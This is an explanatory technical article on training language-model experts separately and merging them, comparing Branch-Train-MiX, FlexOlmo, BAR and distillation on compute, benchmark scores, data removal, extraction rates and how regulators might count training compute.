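The share of the budget that went to joint finetuning also depends on whether it is measured in operations or GPU time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues put it at 23% of compute, which matches the share of operations. If the merged model trained at the same speed as the upcycled one, finetuning it on 80 billion tokens took about 320 GPU-days, or 35% of the GPU time.

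### The seed's share of the compute

The 926 GPU-days exclude the pretraining of the seed model, Llama-2 7B, which took the most compute. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that pretraining it on 2 trillion tokens took 184,320 GPU-hours, or 7,680 GPU-days, on Nvidia A100 chips. Adding the two GPU-day figures would be misleading because the GPUs Sukhbaatar and colleagues used, which they do not name, apparently performed about 2.4 times as many operations per day as the A100s.

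Counting operations avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a common rule of thumb for transformer language models: training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two are for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. For an MoE model, only the active parameters count. The rule gives these totals:

| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Share |
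|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the seed | 6 × 6.7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²² | 77% |
| Training the three experts | 6 × 6.7 billion × 453 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | 18% |
| Joint finetuning | 6 × 11.1 billion × 80 billion | 0.5 × 10²² | 5% |

Roughly three quarters of the compute behind the final model therefore went into the seed, which Meta had trained in the ordinary synchronised way. The embarrassingly parallel stage used less than a fifth. A laboratory that downloads a finished seed doesn't have to pretrain it, so BTX can still be a way to extend an existing model with relatively little compute. The experiments don't give much reason to think that it could replace most of the synchronised training for a model built from scratch.

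By the same rule, training Llama-2 13B took 15.6 × 10²² operations, about one and a half times the BTX total of 10.4 × 10²². BTX needed less compute in large part because its extra training was in subjects that the benchmarks test.

### What Meta left untested

Sukhbaatar and colleagues had enough compute for only three domains and four experts. They expected the advantage of parallel training to grow with the number of domains, though each additional expert would increase the memory the merged model needs.

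Meta reported results for only three ways of dividing the new compute between separate and joint training. Joint training took none of it in BTM, which scored 43.4, 23% in BTX (47.9) and 100% in sparse upcycling with equal GPU time (47.3). The small difference between BTX and upcycling suggests that the exact split may not matter much over a wide range, but an untested split could do better.

Meta's researchers did not finetune the merged model to follow instructions or train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They left both to future work, although their main argument for merging the experts was the need for a single network that could go through these steps.

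## What separate training makes possible and what it still requires

Separate training keeps a hardware failure in one run from stopping the others, and it lets teams work independently. It could also let data stay with its owner and let a developer add or replace one skill without retraining the rest.

Until the merge, BTX lets teams work separately and keeps a failure in one training run from affecting the others. The joint finetuning that follows is a single run that needs data from every domain in one place. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had all the data, but a hospital and a newspaper that cannot share their text could not follow the published method.

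### Training beside a frozen module

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues published in July 2025, removes joint training. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner turns this model into a small MoE model with two expert modules per layer, both copied from the public feedforward layer. One copy and the self-attention layers stay frozen, meaning that their parameters do not change. The owner trains only the other copy and that copy's part of the router, using 50 billion tokens of private data.

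Each new module therefore learns to work alongside the public one. Since all the owners use the same frozen parts, their modules can later be combined into one model without averaging the attention layers, which never changed.

The router needs a similar arrangement. Its matrix has one row per module, and in FlexOlmo each owner supplies one row. The owner runs 1,000 documents through an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The average of those lists is the starting value of the row, which then trains together with the module. Merging stacks the rows:

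W = [r_public; r₁; r₂; …; r_n]

The weakness is that each owner's row trains only against the public row, never against another owner's. If a token scores 1.0 for the public module, 1.4 for news and 1.6 for academic papers, the router has been trained to rank either private module above the public one, but not to rank the two private modules against each other. Shi and colleagues subtract a small amount from every private module's score, so that each must outscore the public module by a margin to rank above it. They also offer an optional last step that trains only the router, on public documents that resemble each owner's data.

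The table shows the main comparison, which uses a public module and experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The "unrestricted" models were trained by sparse upcycling on all the pooled data. They need about twice as much compute as FlexOlmo to process the same text, so the equal-compute version was trained on half the data.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average of eight categories |
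|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| BTX, finetuned on public data only | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| BTM | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| Unrestricted MoE, equal compute | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted MoE, equal data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on all the pooled data with twice the compute. At equal compute, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than the pooled model. Most of its average lead over BTM comes from mathematics. In the other seven categories it led by an average of only 0.9 points, and BTM was better at code.

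No one could pool private data in the experiment, so Shi and colleagues finetuned the merged BTX model on general web text alone, which they acknowledge is not ideal. The router was therefore trained on little of the material that the mathematics and code modules were meant for. The score of 40.0 suggests that BTX depends on the data used to finetune the merged model, but it is weak evidence of how FlexOlmo would compare with BTX as Meta trained it.

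FlexOlmo also takes more compute to run than a single expert. The full version, with seven private modules and one public one, has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

### Removing data, and extracting it

A data owner can withdraw from FlexOlmo by having its module and router row deleted. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. BTM also allows removal, but BTX does not, because joint finetuning lets every domain's data influence the layers that all tokens use.

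Deletion does not protect the data while the module is in use. To measure how often text could be extracted, Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation matched the original almost exactly. The extraction rate was 1.6% for an ordinary mathematics expert and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics module. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on this data, probably because some openings lead to predictable text.

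The mathematics set was the smallest and the expert trained on it three times, so the other sets would probably leak less. Still, 0.7% is about 70 documents out of 10,000, which may be acceptable for textbooks but would be hard to defend for medical records. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the parameters.

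### Why experts drift apart

Shi and colleagues built FlexOlmo around a frozen module because they found that experts trained entirely alone moved too far from the seed model and from one another to merge well. A version of FlexOlmo without this coordinated training averaged 38.8, lower than the mathematics expert on its own (42.5).

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, found the same problem when averaging whole models. They trained a mathematics expert and a code expert from the same 4-billion-parameter model, then averaged them with different weights. As the code expert's share rose, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no intermediate average matched both experts. The averages worked much better when each expert's training data was 70% from its own domain and 30% from the other's. Mixing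 the data this way is simple for a developer who holds all of it, but it doesn't help owners who cannot share theirs.

A common starting point also helps, though the evidence that it is essential is weaker. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained small specialists and combined their final outputs, as BTM does, but with a learned router. When the specialists started from different checkpoints of one pretraining run, the combined model's improvement over the base model fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%. This result shows that a shared start is useful, but it does not establish the abstract's claim that one is necessary, and even the mismatched specialists came from the same run.

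The router mattered more. The combined model was 1.2% worse than the best specialist when every specialist had equal weight, but 7.7% better with a trained router. A single larger model trained centrally on all the data was 10.9% better than the best specialist. This larger model had about 3.5 times as many parameters as one specialist and took correspondingly more compute to train, but the combined model also has to run all three specialists for every token. A developer who can pool the data and has enough compute for the larger run may have little reason to split the training.

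### Extending the idea to reinforcement learning

FlexOlmo and BTX both join experts during pretraining, before the model learns to follow instructions. *Train Separately, Merge Together*, published in April 2026, extends separate training to later stages of training with Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR). BAR adds mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that can already hold a conversation. Each expert trains beside a frozen module that preserves the original model, as in FlexOlmo.

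The mathematics and code experts go through more pretraining on domain text, then finetuning on example answers, and then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts need only the finetuning.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new module did not work here. With the shared layers frozen, the mathematics expert's reward stayed flat during reinforcement learning. The tool-use expert had to learn special tokens that the original model had never used. It scored 20.3 on tool use with the embeddings and output layer frozen, and 46.4 with them trainable. The paper's explanation is that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feedforward layers can hold, while the later stages change behaviour, including which earlier tokens the model attends to.

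BAR therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages. They all stay frozen during the extra pretraining. The embeddings and output layer can change from finetuning onward, and the attention layers can change only during reinforcement learning. BAR then averages the changed layers across the experts. FlexOlmo avoided this averaging, but it probably does less harm here than it would after long pretraining, because the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) is 1,500 times lower during reinforcement learning than at its peak in pretraining.

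A final stage trains only the router, on 5% of the finetuning examples from all the domains. This is far less data than BTX's joint finetuning uses, but data owners would still have to share some of their examples.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Chat | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| BTX | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 36.4 | 46.7 |
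| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Full retraining | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 50.5 |

BAR came within 1.4 points of a single model retrained on everything. Its lead over BTX comes entirely from code, where it scored 17.8 points higher. On the other six categories, BTX was ahead by an average of 0.2 points, with clear leads in mathematics and tool use. The paper attributes this pattern to drift, meaning that fully independent experts can perform better in their own subjects but merge less well. That fits the code result but does not explain why the mathematics expert, which was just as independent, merged so well.

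This BTX baseline also differs from Meta's recipe in that the researchers combined its experts by training the router, whereas Meta trained the whole merged model. Meta's test with frozen expert modules suggests that this difference could matter, because the averaged attention layers could still adapt in that test. Nobody has yet reported a comparison between BTX with full joint finetuning and BAR on the same budget.

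Adding new skills with BAR weakened an existing one. The chat score fell by 10.2 points from the starting model, a drop that isn't visible in BAR's average score. BAR also has to run all five modules for every token to reach its reported average. With only two running, which is the BTX default, the average dropped to 38.8, so BAR loses most of the computational saving that usually justifies an MoE model.

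### Adding or replacing one skill

BAR's clearest practical advantage is easier maintenance. When the researchers replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the merged model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points. Only the new expert and the router needed training.

Training experts separately saves more compute as the number of updates grows. Suppose training on one domain takes one unit of compute and a developer adds five domains one at a time. Retraining on everything after each addition takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units, while training only the new expert each time takes 5 in total, plus a little for the router. Replacing the starting model brings no such saving, because the developer then has to retrain every expert.

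Adding an expert to an ordinary BTX model is difficult because the router's matrix has no row for it. *Nexus* (Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a small network that converts a description of any domain's data into a router row. The network produces a row for a new domain immediately, and a short finetuning run then adjusts the model. After a code expert was added and the model was finetuned on 1 billion tokens, Nexus scored 18.8% higher on code, in relative terms, than the same model with an ordinary router. Half of the finetuning data came from the earlier domains and the original pretraining mix, so the developer still needed access to old data.

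Branch-Train-Stitch leaves the seed and the experts unchanged and trains small connecting layers between them. Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) report in *BTS* that this makes experts easy to remove and lets developers add new ones with little training, though all the connected models have to run.

### How developers join specialists in 2026

Several developers now train specialists separately but combine them by methods other than BTX. The most common method in recent technical reports is on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from several specialist teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, which then teach a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) two.

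The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that domain gives its probabilities for each token along the way. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position is the sum over all possible tokens v of

s(v) · log(s(v) / t(v))

where s is the student's probability and t is the teacher's. If the student gives two tokens 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

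*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* rejects the alternative of training the student on answers the teachers wrote, because those answers do not contain the student's own mistakes and so would not show it how to continue after making them.

Distillation avoids several of BTX's difficulties. It never averages parameters, so it does not matter how far the specialists have drifted apart, and the final model does not grow with the number of specialists. But it requires another joint training run, with prompts from every domain and access to all the teachers. Solar's twelve 250-billion-parameter teachers did not fit on the GPUs together, so its developers kept them in ordinary memory and loaded each one when needed. Developers also cannot remove a specialist's influence by deleting a module. Balancing the domains remains a problem as well. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces uneven results to several causes,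 including differences in answer length and in the gap between each teacher and the student.

Plain weight averaging is also still used in production. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a model at T-Tech that handles 116 million requests a month. They finetuned one model on all domains together, then used reinforcement learning to train three copies, one each for general tasks, instruction following and calling software functions, and averaged their weights. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on both instruction following and function calling had improved the former but pushed the latter below its starting level.

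Averaging whole models failed badly in the BAR experiments when the experts had gone through extra pretraining, scoring 6.5. Without that stage, it scored 36.9. Together with T-Tech's result, this suggests that simple averaging can work when the experts share most of their training and are trained separately only near the end.

### Counting the compute

Any rule that applies to models above a certain amount of training compute has to specify whether separately trained branches count towards the merged model's total. BTX still begins with one large central run, so counting only the seed's pretraining would miss only a little under a quarter of the compute used for Meta's model. That share would grow with more experts. Ten experts, each trained for as long as Meta's mathematics expert, would together use about as much compute as the seed.
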